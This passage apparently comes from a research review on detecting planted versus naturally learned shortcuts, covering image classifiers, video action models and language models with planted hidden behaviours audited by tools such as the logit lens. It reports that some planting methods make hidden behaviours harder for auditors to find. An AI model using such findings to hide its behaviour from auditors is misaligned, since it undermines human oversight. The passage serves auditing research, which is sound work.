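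The main weakness of all these experiments is that a planted shortcut may not resemble a natural one. A tag has sharp edges and appears in every image of its class, whereas a natural scene cue is more varied, overlaps with other cues and may contribute only a little to each prediction.

Planting can also leave its own traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models with planted behaviours or beliefs, and reported that comparing a model's internal activity before and after such training can reveal what the training was about. There is no comparable before-and-after pair for a shortcut that a network learned gradually during its original training.

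In *AuditBench*, the results depended strongly on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour. Letting a model continue raw text worked especially well on the document-trained models, reaching 86.6% in one group, probably because they had trained on raw text about the behaviour. Part of that tool's success may therefore come from the planting method.

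The most direct warning comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers gave a language model a transcript of another model's behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. They had run the changed prompts, so they knew the answers. Three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

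The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it. But one tool's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour, so the predictor had to guess the link. This is the gap between showing that a model encodes a feature and showing that it uses that feature. The task also differs from an auditing game, so the lack of improvement may not be entirely due to the behaviours being natural. Repeating the prediction task on planted behaviours would help separate the two explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that intervene on the model, such as activation patching, because these could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict.

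However, planting a behaviour doesn't always make it easier to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, which can make some tools less effective. They retrained 80 models from an earlier study to follow the same hidden decision rules with less damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more one tool, the logit lens, tended to improve at recovering the rule. The logit lens translates a model's internal activity into words, so it may work poorly on a model that no longer produces normal text.

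Researchers can make planted shortcuts more realistic by varying their strength. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) put a watermark on different proportions of the zebra images in a training set. Once about 15% of the zebra images had a watermark, a summary of heat maps over many images clearly showed its influence. The networks still relied on useful features such as the eyes at that point, so the method could detect a shortcut alongside the intended concept. Wang and colleagues gave their own language models biases that a medical model might plausibly learn, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They checked each bias with matched questions that left out the relevant detail about the patient.

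### The missing experiment on video

No published study appears to have planted a shortcut in a video action model to find out which verification methods detect it. The toy experiment with moving coloured blobs did plant one, but to test a training method.

The closest recent work on video is *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026), which introduces a method that produces one mask for the pixels that matter to an action model and another for the frames that matter. On a dataset of kitchen videos, the frame mask kept an average of only 0.8 of 8 frames for the verb "wash", while the model remained about 90% confident. Vasu and colleagues call this a candidate shortcut that should be tested by intervention. Nobody had planted this shortcut in the model, so there is no ground truth to show whether the method identified a real one.

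The computer-generated people in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* would be a good starting point for such a study, because the same movement can appear in any setting. Researchers could train some networks on videos where every golf swing takes place in the stadium, others on videos with a few exceptions, and others on videos where action and place are unrelated. They could also train networks with a shortcut based on clothing or on a dynamic cue such as camera shake. Investigators who didn't know which network was which would then test them all with heat maps, probes and edited videos.

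Researchers could use the same networks to check the edited videos. A network that relies only on the background should do no better than guessing once the background is gone. If such a network had scored well on the UCF101 clips with boxes, researchers would have noticed the leftover snow much sooner.
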